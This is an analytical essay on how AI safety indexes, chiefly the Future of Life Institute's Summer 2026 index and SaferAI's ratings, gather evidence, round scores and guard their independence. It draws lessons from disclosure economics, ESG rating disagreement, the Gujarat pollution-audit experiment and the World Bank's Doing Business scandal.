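One might still expect a company with good practices to want everyone to know about them. Two economists each formalized this intuition in 1981. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* describes a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says there are at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a higher price. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

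The argument also works with a group of firms. Suppose that five firms have true qualities of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and that the audience credits every silent firm with the average quality of the silent group. If all five are silent, each gets credit for a 2. The firms with qualities 4 and 3 can do better by disclosing, so they do. Their departure lowers the average of the rest, which gives the next firm a reason to speak:

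| Qualities of the silent firms | Credit each one gets | Firms that now gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 and 3 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | None |

Only the worst firm stays silent, so the audience knows exactly how bad it is. Economists call this process unravelling. If AI developers behaved like these firms, a grader could safely give every silent company an F.

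The result changes if each firm loses 1.2 points by disclosing, perhaps because rivals learn from what it publishes or lawyers have to review it. When all five are silent, the best firm still gains by disclosing, since 4 minus 1.2 is 2.8, which is more than 2. The firm with quality 3 would get only 1.8, so at first it stays silent. Once the best firm has disclosed, the average of the silent group falls to 1.5, and the firm with quality 3 gains by disclosing too. The remaining three have an average of 1. The firm with quality 2 would get only 0.8 by disclosing, so it stays silent, and the process stops.

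The silent group now includes an average firm as well as the worst one, and the audience can't tell them apart. Silence is still some evidence of lower quality, because the silent firms average 1 in quality and the whole group averages 2. But anyone who assumed that a silent firm was the worst would be wrong about two of the three.

A grader could respond by giving every silent firm a zero. The firm with quality 2 would then disclose, because it would end up with 0.8 instead of zero. The firm with quality 1 would lose 0.2 by disclosing, so it would stay silent and get a lower grade than it deserves. A harsh rule can bring out more information, but it is unfair to some of the firms that stay silent.

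Grossman's argument depends on other conditions besides cost. His buyer can check every claim for free after the sale, and his seller knows how good the product is. If the seller won't guarantee a claim, the buyer treats him as if he had said nothing. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The claim is easy to make and nobody can verify it, partly because "best" is so vague. Some survey answers can't be verified either. Anthropic told the institute that it takes a "nuanced rigorous approach to safeguards" for internal use, which may well be true but gives a grader nothing to test. An AI developer may also not know how safe its own model is, and if it has never tested for some danger, it has no result to hide.

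In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can withhold data about his product but can't misreport it. The buyer must be able to detect that he is withholding something. She then assumes that the missing information is very unfavourable, so he does best to disclose everything. A grader that asks every company the same questions can more easily notice when one doesn't answer, but it still can't tell whether that company is withholding bad results or has no results at all.

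Companies may also stay silent because they don't know what their audience wants. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) presents this uncertainty as an exception to the unravelling argument. Military work is a plausible example, since a detailed account would reassure some readers and appal others. In *Strategic Information Disclosure*, Hotz and Xiao show that a firm with a high-quality product may keep quiet even when disclosure costs nothing. Buyers who learn more about competing products may become more sensitive to price, and the resulting price war can hurt good and bad firms alike. This explanation applies less clearly to silence about AI safety, because few customers seem to choose a chatbot by comparing safety practices.

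In most cases, a missing answer should lower a grader's estimate of a company's safety only a little. It should count for more when the company must know the answer and could give it with little effort or risk. For example, any company can say whether it has a whistleblowing policy without revealing a trade secret. A company's refusal to describe how it protects its model weights is much weaker evidence of poor safety, because a careful company has good reasons to refuse.

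Public pressure may still get some companies to answer. In its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute told Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete the survey, but only Meta did so in 2026.

### Letting companies check the draft

A grader can make fewer mistakes by showing each company the draft before publication. The company knows its own policies and can quickly spot a missed document, an outdated version or a misread clause. This helps most when the grader has a small staff and dozens of indicators to cover.

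The Summer 2026 index contains errors that such a review might have caught. In the published survey table, OpenAI's answer about whether it released the same model it had tested seems to belong to Google DeepMind. It refers to "3.1 Pro", a Gemini model, and matches Google DeepMind's answer word for word. If reviewers saw the same table, they may have judged OpenAI on another company's conduct. The form also asks about each company's most capable public model but lists old ones, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 instead, and Anthropic referred to Claude Opus 4.7.

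The drawback of letting companies review a draft is that they have little reason to report errors in their favour. Suppose a grader makes ten mistakes about a company, five that raise its score and five that lower it. The company will point out only the five that lower it. Every correction may be justified, but the final score will be too high, whereas the original mistakes might have cancelled out. A company that ignores the draft gets no boost, so the gap between cooperative and uncooperative companies grows for reasons unrelated to safety.

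A company may also use the review to argue about the grade itself. It could threaten to sue, ask for more time, or hint that it won't answer next year's survey. Advance notice also lets it prepare a rebuttal or hastily publish a policy that fills a gap. The new policy may be a good result if the company follows it, but the grader has little time to find out whether it does.

Graders differ on whether to take these risks. The Stanford team let developers contest their scores before it published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's account of its method doesn't mention companies reviewing the grading sheets or draft grades. The institute gave the sheets to its panel on 3 June, the same day it stopped collecting evidence, which left little time for companies to review them first.

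The institute could let companies check the facts about themselves without letting them bargain over their grades. It could send each company only the factual entries about it, before the panel sees them, and set a short deadline for corrections. It could ask for a document supporting each correction and publish a list of the changes. Its staff should also recheck a sample of the favourable entries that the company did not dispute, since nobody else has a reason to.

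METR's work with OpenAI is a good example of how to disclose a company's part in a review. OpenAI reviewed METR's findings from testing a model before its release and had some details redacted. METR said publicly that it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know that OpenAI saw the draft and what METR says it did not change.

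## Turning the evidence into a grade

A grader has to decide what each item of evidence is worth and combine dozens of these judgements into one grade. It can ask experts to weigh the evidence as they see fit, as the Future of Life Institute does, or use a formula with fixed weights, as SaferAI does.

### From seven reviewers to one letter

The Future of Life Institute produced its Summer 2026 grades in four steps:

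1. It gave each of its seven reviewers the domains that matched their expertise, so not every reviewer graded every domain.
2. The reviewers read the grading sheets and gave each company a letter for each of their domains, using the absolute standard in the sheets. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count.
3. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, using the American grade-point scale: A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to D- at 0.7 and F at 0.
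4. It averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score, which it converted back into a letter.

The reviewers are volunteers, and the sheets fill about 85 pages. The panel for the Future of Life Institute's preceding edition had ten days to do the grading. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and quotes some of the reviewers' comments without names. These are the published results:

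| Developer | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
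| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F |

The indicators have no fixed weights, but each of the six domains counts for a sixth of the overall score. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, publishing system prompts counts for 1/60 of the overall score and having a strategy for existential safety counts for 1/24. The institute does not explain in its account of the method why it weights the domains equally.

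Averaging also lets a high grade in one domain make up for a low grade in another. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing offsets its D+ for existential safety. Someone who thinks openness can't make up for lacking a plan to control the technology could instead use each company's lowest domain grade as its overall grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

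### Which way the scores round

Anthropic's 2.66 lies between a C+ (2.3) and a B- (2.7) and is much closer to the B-, but the institute gave it a C+. All nine overall grades fit a simple rule: a company gets the highest letter whose value it has reached. In other words, the institute rounds down. If it rounded to the nearest letter value instead, six of the nine companies would move up a step:

| Developer | Score | Published grade | Grade if rounded to the nearest value |
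|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute seems to round domain scores down too. Z.ai got three Fs, a D-, a D and a C-. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, those scores could be at most 0.35 for each F, 0.85 for the D-, 1.15 for the D and 1.85 for the C-. Their average could then be no higher than 0.82, but Z.ai's published average is 0.88.

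The Future of Life Institute rounded scores down in more than one edition. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), Anthropic got a C+ for 2.64 and xAI a D for 1.23, and the winter 2025 grades fit the same rule. Rounding down is reasonable, since readers may take a B- to mean that a company has reached the B- standard. But the institute should say that it does this. The note under its table calls the numbers both "grade boundaries" and "letter values", and doesn't explain how scores between two of them are graded.

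Some of the index's most quotable findings depend on how it rounds scores. The Future of Life Institute stresses that no company scored above a C+, and eWeek put this in its headline. If scores were rounded to the nearest grade value, Anthropic would have received a B- in each of the last three editions. The institute also presents inadequate safety as a global problem because the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. With rounding to the nearest value, only Mistral would fail.

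Rounding down also gives the strictest reviewer extra influence. Suppose three reviewers give a company B-, B- and C+. The average is 2.57, so the published grade is a C+, although most of the panel chose a B-. If they instead give it C+, C+ and B-, the average is 2.43 and the grade is still a C+, so the one generous reviewer doesn't change the result.

It also makes F a wide grade, covering every score from 0 up to 0.7, whereas a D- covers only 0.7 to 1.0. xAI gets the same letter as Mistral even though its score is closer to Z.ai's.

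### How much one reviewer can change

If *n* reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a grade by a full letter, such as from C to B, the domain score rises by 1/*n* and the overall score by a sixth of that, or 1/(6*n*). With four reviewers, the overall score rises by 1/24, or about 0.04, which is roughly what Anthropic needed for a B-. One reviewer changing one grade could therefore have changed the index's headline. The increase would be 0.056 with three reviewers and 0.024 with all seven.

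The Future of Life Institute required at least three reviewers to grade each domain in the winter 2025 edition. Its 2026 account omits this rule, and the institute doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain that year.

Other companies besides Anthropic were also near a boundary. OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, Google DeepMind was 0.01 above the minimum for a C, and Meta was 0.02 above the minimum for a D+. If one of four reviewers had lowered a single domain grade for Google DeepMind from C to C-, its overall score would have fallen by 0.0125, which was probably enough to lower its overall grade to a C-.

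Small changes in score between editions can therefore look more important than they are. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and its grade fell from C+ to C. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. The institute's table has a downward arrow for OpenAI and none for Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's fall of 0.03 could easily have come from changes to the index. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the institute added two indicators on current harms. On a panel of four, replacing a reviewer who would have given OpenAI a B with one who would have given it a C would alone lower the overall score by 0.04. OpenAI's lower grade is therefore very weak evidence that its practices got worse. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is much harder to explain this way, since it would take about twelve such replacements.

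### Checking the text against the table

The Future of Life Institute writes in its summary that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety. This is literally true, but most readers would assume that at least one company got a C-, when the highest grade in the institute's table is a D+. The overall grade of C+ given to OpenAI in one passage is also one step too high.

The writers may have worked from a draft that rounded differently. A domain score of 1.6, for example, is a D+ if rounded down but a C- if rounded to the nearest grade, and rounding to the nearest grade also makes OpenAI's 2.28 a C+. However, the same sentence that gives OpenAI a C+ also gives Anthropic a C+ for 2.66, which is correct only if scores are rounded down, so carelessness is at least as likely an explanation.

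Readers can't check some other claims. The institute says that Anthropic leads in five of the six domains and OpenAI leads in risk assessment. But three companies share a C+ in risk assessment, and Anthropic and OpenAI share a D+ in existential safety. The institute must have based these claims on the numerical domain scores, which it leaves out of its table.

A check like this takes an hour and needs no access to any company. A mismatch means nobody compared the text carefully with the table before publication, so readers should rely on the table and look up important details in the grading sheets. The check doesn't show whether the reviewers judged the companies well, since they could have judged badly even if everything had matched and the arithmetic was correct.

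### Expert discretion and fixed weights

SaferAI's scores are much easier to trace to individual criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gives the weights and scores from SaferAI's July 2025 ratings. Risk identification makes up 25% of the total, and 40% of that is for classifying known risks. Half of this portion depends on whether a company covers the risks described in the literature, and half on whether it justifies leaving any out, so each criterion is worth 5% of the total (25% × 40% × 50%).

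Anthropic scored 50% on covering known risks and 10% on justifying exclusions, for an average of 30%. Readers who think the second score should also be 50% can calculate that Anthropic's total would rise by two percentage points. They can also trace surprising results to individual criteria. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI scored 57% on setting a risk tolerance and Anthropic scored 7%. Much of the gap comes from two criteria that require a numerical tolerance. xAI scored 75% and 50% on these, while Anthropic scored zero on both.

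Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can work out how the reviewers arrived at Anthropic's B- for its safety framework. The quoted comments show some of what the reviewers noticed, such as the framework's detail and the company's retreat from its pledge to pause, but not how much each point counted or whether one reviewer gave an A and another a C-. A company that wants a better grade can read the institute's recommendations, but it can't calculate which improvement would raise its grade most.

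Fixed weights can make a score seem more objective than it is. SaferAI gives the classification of known risks twice the weight of the search for unknown ones, and a thoughtful person might reverse this. The score on each criterion is also a matter of opinion, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Two careful readers could give the same paragraph 25% and 50%. Other people can reproduce the total with SaferAI's formula only if they accept the individual scores, but SaferAI publishes its quotations and reasoning, so they can dispute each score separately.

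A formula also works badly when one flaw undermines everything else. Suppose a company has excellent danger thresholds, but nobody there has the authority to stop a release when a model crosses one. Under fixed weights, the company loses only the points for decision-making. An expert may conclude that the thresholds are worth very little. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reasoned this way when they described xAI's thresholds as "effectively non-binding".

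This flexibility makes grading less consistent. A reviewer with no fixed weights can count a practice heavily against one company and ignore it at another, as may have happened to Anthropic over military work. The institute admits that letting experts choose the weights is in tension with treating every company alike.

There is a decent case for keeping individual grades confidential, since most of the reviewers are academics who might hesitate to fail a company that could fund their research or hire their students. But the institute could publish the individual grades for each domain without names and still protect the reviewers fairly well. It could also set default weights and let reviewers depart from them if they explain why. Reviewers could then still respond to a fatal flaw, and readers could see when they had done so.

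### How often graders disagree

Finance offers a much larger test of how far graders agree about the same companies. Many investors use ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, which covers areas such as emissions, working conditions and board independence. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six prominent agencies. On a scale where 1 means that two agencies' ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they have no linear relationship, the correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71.

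The average correlation between agencies' ESG ratings was 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. A company in the top tenth of one agency's ESG ratings could be below average in another's. Berg and colleagues give two reasons why ESG ratings agree less. Creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability of default, whereas people disagree about what good ESG performance is. Financial reporting standards have also converged over a century, while companies have broad discretion over what they report on ESG.

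To find out why, they took 924 companies that all six agencies had rated in 2014 and sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories. They estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category, then divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The agencies assess the same thing differently, for instance judging labour practices by staff turnover or by court cases | 56% |
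| Scope | One agency covers something that another leaves out, such as lobbying | 38% |
| Weight | The agencies differ on how much each category should count | 6% |

These shares depend somewhat on the method. When the researchers used a different statistical technique, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little.

If AI graders are similar, the choice between discretion and fixed weights may affect the grades less than expected. Two graders who agreed on every weight could still give very different grades because they interpreted the evidence differently. Publishing a formula wouldn't fix this, but publishing the reasons for each score would help readers see where the graders disagree.

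The ESG study also found a "rater effect". An agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in others, beyond what the other agencies' scores for the company would predict. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that agencies assign analysts to companies, so an analyst's general impression of a company affects every score. The Future of Life Institute assigns reviewers to domains instead, which should reduce the problem, but a reviewer who grades several domains may still carry an impression of a company from one to the next.

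Berg and colleagues learned of another possible cause from S&P Global, one of the agencies. Some agencies give a company a good score on an indicator only if it answers the matching survey question, however well it performs. A company that ignores the survey would then score badly in many categories at once. An AI reviewer who gives little credit for undocumented practices could produce the same pattern.

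There are too few AI developers to compare graders properly. Five companies with published safety frameworks appear in both the study by Stelling and colleagues and the Summer 2026 index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Converting the institute's letter grades for safety frameworks into numbers gives a correlation of about 0.90 with SaferAI's overall scores, far higher than for any pair of ESG agencies. But the institute's panel used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, so the two graders were not independent. Some companies had also revised their frameworks between the two assessments.

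Two graders' scores can correlate highly even if one grader is much stricter. If one scored every company exactly 20 points lower than the other, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. Correlations are useful for checking whether graders rank companies in a similar order, but not for deciding whether OpenAI's framework deserves a C+ or a fail.

### What to publish with a grade

An average can hide disagreement among reviewers. If four reviewers agree that a company is mediocre and each give it a C, its average is 2.0. The average is also 2.0 if two give it an A and two give it an F, even though none of them thinks it deserves a C and they disagree about something fundamental, perhaps whether releasing a model openly is reckless.

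A grader should therefore publish the lowest and highest grade in each domain, along with the number of reviewers. It could also estimate the standard error, which is how much the score would typically vary if it had picked other reviewers with similar expertise. Suppose four reviewers give a company B, C+, C and C- in a domain. The average is 2.25, with a standard error of about 0.28. If reviewers disagreed this much in all six domains, and their differences in one domain were unrelated to those in another, the standard error of the overall score would be about 0.11, almost three times the gap between Anthropic's score and a B-.

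The true figure could be higher, because a reviewer who is strict in one domain is probably strict in others. But strictness matters less when comparing companies, since each reviewer grades all of them in a given domain. Readers can therefore trust Anthropic's large lead over Meta more than either company's exact letter grade.

The grader should also state its rounding rule and publish the numerical domain scores, so that readers can check the result and try different weights. Berg and colleagues similarly urge ESG agencies to explain what they cover, how they measure it and how they combine the results. If the panel changes, the grader could ask the reviewers who stayed to grade both editions, then publish the change in their scores separately. This would have helped show whether OpenAI's fall of 0.03 came from a change in the company or in the panel.

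Graders do not all need to use the same method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find useful information in ESG ratings even though the raters disagree. They oppose standardising the ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. Disagreement between AI graders can also be informative if readers can find out what the graders disagree about.

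## Keeping the grade independent of payers, funders and causes

A grader may give a particular grade because somebody with power over the grader wants it. A reader who sees only the letter can't tell when this has happened, since graders can also honestly disagree about the same evidence. Much of this power comes from money, because grading takes a lot of work and people can read published grades for free.

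### Who pays

| Who pays | How the payer can punish an unwelcome grade | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| The graded party | Hire a more lenient grader next time | Grades are too generous |
| People who use the grade | Cancel their subscriptions | Grades suit the subscribers, who mostly want accuracy |
| Donors | Stop giving | Grades favour the donors' cause, or their investments |
| The state | Cut the budget or overrule the staff | Grades are kind to allies and harsh on rivals |

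In theory, users are the best source of funding, because an investor who relies on a bad rating loses money. But few people have a reason to subscribe to a grade that is free to everyone, and if only subscribers can see it, it puts little public pressure on the company. Most public grading therefore relies on funding from the graded party, donors or the state.

Credit rating is the best-known case of the graded party paying the grader. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities, chose which agencies would rate them, and paid for the ratings. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. They had a reason to be accurate, since investors would eventually stop trusting an agency whose top-rated securities defaulted, but they collected their fees immediately, before any defaults.

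Those ratings could have been honest mistakes, since many people failed to foresee the fall in American house prices. Two studies cited in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggest that bias also played a part. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities made from bundles of debt. The team that monitored these ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that produced them.

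### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues also ran an experiment on what happens when the graded party no longer chooses or pays its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

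The researchers took all 473 plants of the relevant type in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
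- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what the colleges found. For particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, these are the shares of readings that fell just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

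| System | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

At plants under the old system, auditors had reported only 7% of particulate readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Plants that did just enough to obey the law would also produce readings slightly under the limit, but they would not produce this difference. Across all pollutants, these auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, when the true figure was about 56%. The new system cut this gap of 29 percentage points by 23 points, or about 80%.

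Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Under the new system, where plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors and somebody might check the auditors' work, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. So the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained above the limits. The estimate partly depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme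 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay change had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and without re-checks a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side.

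This is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own assessors can corrupt an assessment, and that changing both can largely fix it. It is weaker evidence about public grades, because the auditors reported to a regulator that could punish the plants. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. Honest reports might have had much less effect if the plants had risked only their reputations.

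### What happened to *Doing Business*

The World Bank's *Doing Business* index ranked countries by how far their laws and regulations helped or hindered small and medium-sized companies. It grew from 133 countries to 190, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. Countries didn't pay for their ranks, so the index avoided the conflict of interest in Gujarat.

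Governments cared a great deal about the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) ran a survey experiment in which the ranking changed how professional investors saw investment opportunities. They also describe how several Indian government agencies worked together to raise India's rank. Saudi Arabia bought advice from the Bank, some of it on subjects the index covered. However, a government can raise its rank without making business much easier. Asia Times reports that critics complained for years that countries often adopted symbolic legal reforms with little real effect.

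China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials repeatedly told the Bank that the ranking didn't reflect their reforms. The Bank was then asking its member governments for more capital, and China was expected to play a key role. In October 2017, the team sent the next edition to the printer with China in 85th place, because countries close to it in the ranking had improved more. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, reconstructed what happened next. The Bank had hired their law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate, and they reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

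Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to work out China's rank with Hong Kong's data included. China would have risen to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. The team then considered using only the better of China's two cities, Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have raised other countries too. Finally, a few managers looked for data they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries. They changed three data points, including one on a Chinese law on secured loans that experts interpreted differently. China's score rose by almost a point, and the Bank published its rank as 78th, the same as the year before.

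Machen and colleagues concluded that pressure from Georgieva and her adviser, Simeon Djankov, helped produce these changes. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The IMF (2021) said its board was reviewing the matter, and she kept her post. The investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of wrongdoing.

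Two years later, a draft list of the most improved countries had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, who now oversaw the index, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. When a check confirmed Jordan's data, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Machen and colleagues thought this was probably partly a reward for Saudi Arabia's importance to the Bank, including as a buyer of its advice. First place would also make the advice look effective. Djankov said the push came from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied it.

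The Bank had an early warning in January 2018, when its chief economist, Paul Romer, publicly criticised the index and resigned twelve days later, according to the Center for Global Development's *Data Manipulation Scandal Could Topple Heads*. Many of the employees who made the changes were afraid to complain and didn't approach management until Djankov had left. The Bank paused the index after staff reported the problems in June 2020, and announced in September 2021 that it was ending the index (World Bank, 2021).

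Its replacement, *Business Ready*, appeared in 2024. Outsiders can reproduce the results from the raw data, and the first edition had no overall ranking, according to Site Selection's *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version*. Without an overall ranking, governments have less reason to fight over the results, but they may also have less reason to care about them.

### Why influential grades attract pressure

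Suppose a higher rank is worth $10 million to a government. It could earn the rank through reforms costing $8 million, or spend $1 million pressuring the grader. Either would be worthwhile, but pressure is much cheaper. If the rank were worth only $500,000, the government would do neither. A more influential grade can therefore encourage both better behaviour and more interference, so the grader has to make interference harder as its influence grows.

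A graded party can put pressure on a grader only if it has something the grader wants. The World Bank needed capital from the governments it ranked, and it sold advice to some of them. A grader that takes no money from companies may still want their survey answers, access to their models, or invitations to their meetings.

Graders who feel strongly about an organisation can also distort its grade without any outside pressure, by bending the rules to get the result they sincerely believe is right. Djankov suspected that Azerbaijan's government had influenced the people who supplied data about the country. His team checked and confirmed the large majority of the reforms, but he ordered it not to count reforms in three areas. He also brought forward a change in method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Djankov maintained that both decisions made the index more accurate, but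 several employees thought he had a grudge against the country.

### The interests behind the AI grades

Companies can't hire or fire the Future of Life Institute as their grader, so it avoids the conflict of interest that ruined the audits in Gujarat. But some of the evidence it uses is less independent. The institute's reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay the outsiders who test their models, and considered this a limit on the testers' independence. A favourable outside test may therefore deserve less weight than it seems to.

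In the Summer 2026 index, the institute calls itself an independent nonprofit but doesn't name its donors. The index should state whether any major donor owns part of a graded company or a competitor. Such a donor could influence a grade without asking for it, because staff might worry about offending the donor.

The institute is much more open about its cause. It gives companies credit for endorsing a ban on superintelligence, and it recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments. Its case for urgent action would be weaker if it found that most developers were handling the risks well, so it has some reason to prefer low grades, even if no company or donor has ever asked for one.

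SaferAI's position is more like the World Bank's, because it helped G42 write the framework it then graded. Even if G42 paid nothing, SaferAI has an interest in showing that companies do better when they take its advice. G42 may have placed third simply because the advice was good, since a company that works with the people who wrote the criteria is likely to meet more of them.

The Future of Life Institute says it chose its seven reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". It doesn't say what it counts as a conflict. Most of the reviewers are academics, but several have other roles that a company could object to:

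- Sneha Revanur is president of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.
- David Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, and started a well-known public statement on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute quotes him on the index's web page calling the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".
- Yi Zeng is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and chairs a committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence.
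- Robert Trager regularly advises government and industry leaders, according to his biography, which doesn't say which companies they come from.

None of this shows that a reviewer graded unfairly. Krueger may have reached his view of the companies by studying the same evidence he graded. Zeng's posts don't show that he favours Chinese companies, and none of the three got an overall grade above a D-. His knowledge of Chinese rules also helps the panel judge companies working under them.

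But a single reviewer's bias could affect a grade. If four reviewers graded each domain and one of them marked Alibaba Cloud a full letter too high in all six, its overall score would be 0.25 too high. Correcting for that would lower its score from 0.87 to 0.62 and its grade from a D- to an F. The institute doesn't say who graded which domains, so readers can't tell how much influence any reviewer had.

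### Whether a cause disqualifies a grader

Averaging several reviewers' grades cancels out their errors only if those errors differ. If all the reviewers think the industry is reckless, they may all give companies too little benefit of the doubt, and the average will be as biased as the individual grades. The institute chose the panel, the indicators and the evidence, so its views could affect the result even if every reviewer was fair. Companies can also cite the institute's campaigning to dismiss a poor grade without answering the criticism.

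On the other hand, it is hard to see who else would do this work. Grading nine companies takes months, and the companies didn't ask for it. The people most likely to give money or time are those who think the danger is serious. AI Lab Watch had no funding, and by July 2026 Zach Stein-Perlman had not updated it since September 2025. A university can provide some distance, as the Stanford index shows, but universities also rely on outside funding. If a government paid for the grades, its officials might protect domestic companies or edit the findings, as has happened with reports on human rights.

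People without a cause wouldn't necessarily be neutral either. Someone who thinks that human extinction from AI is science fiction would see little value in a company's plan to prevent it, and so couldn't grade the plan sensibly. People who have thought hard about a subject usually have opinions about it, so a panel that excluded everyone with a strong view on AI risk would lose much of the relevant expertise.

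I think an advocate's grade deserves closer checking, not automatic dismissal. A generally pessimistic panel, like a strict reviewer, distorts the letter grades more than the companies' ranking. But advocacy can affect the ranking too, if reviewers favour companies whose leaders share their fears. The panel criticised Mistral partly because its leaders play down the risks of frontier AI. Their view is relevant if it leads Mistral to neglect precautions, but otherwise the panel may just be marking the company down for disagreeing.

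### Safeguards

Publishing the evidence is the most useful safeguard against factual errors and invented results. A company that thinks an advocate has misrepresented its policy can point to the text. A sceptic can use SaferAI's published reasons to compare its treatment of G42 with its treatment of Meta. But publication does less to prevent bias in close calls. The World Bank's managers deliberately chose data changes that they could defend, so an outsider who saw only the final version might have found nothing wrong. A grader should also keep a dated record of every change after the first draft, including the reason and who requested it.

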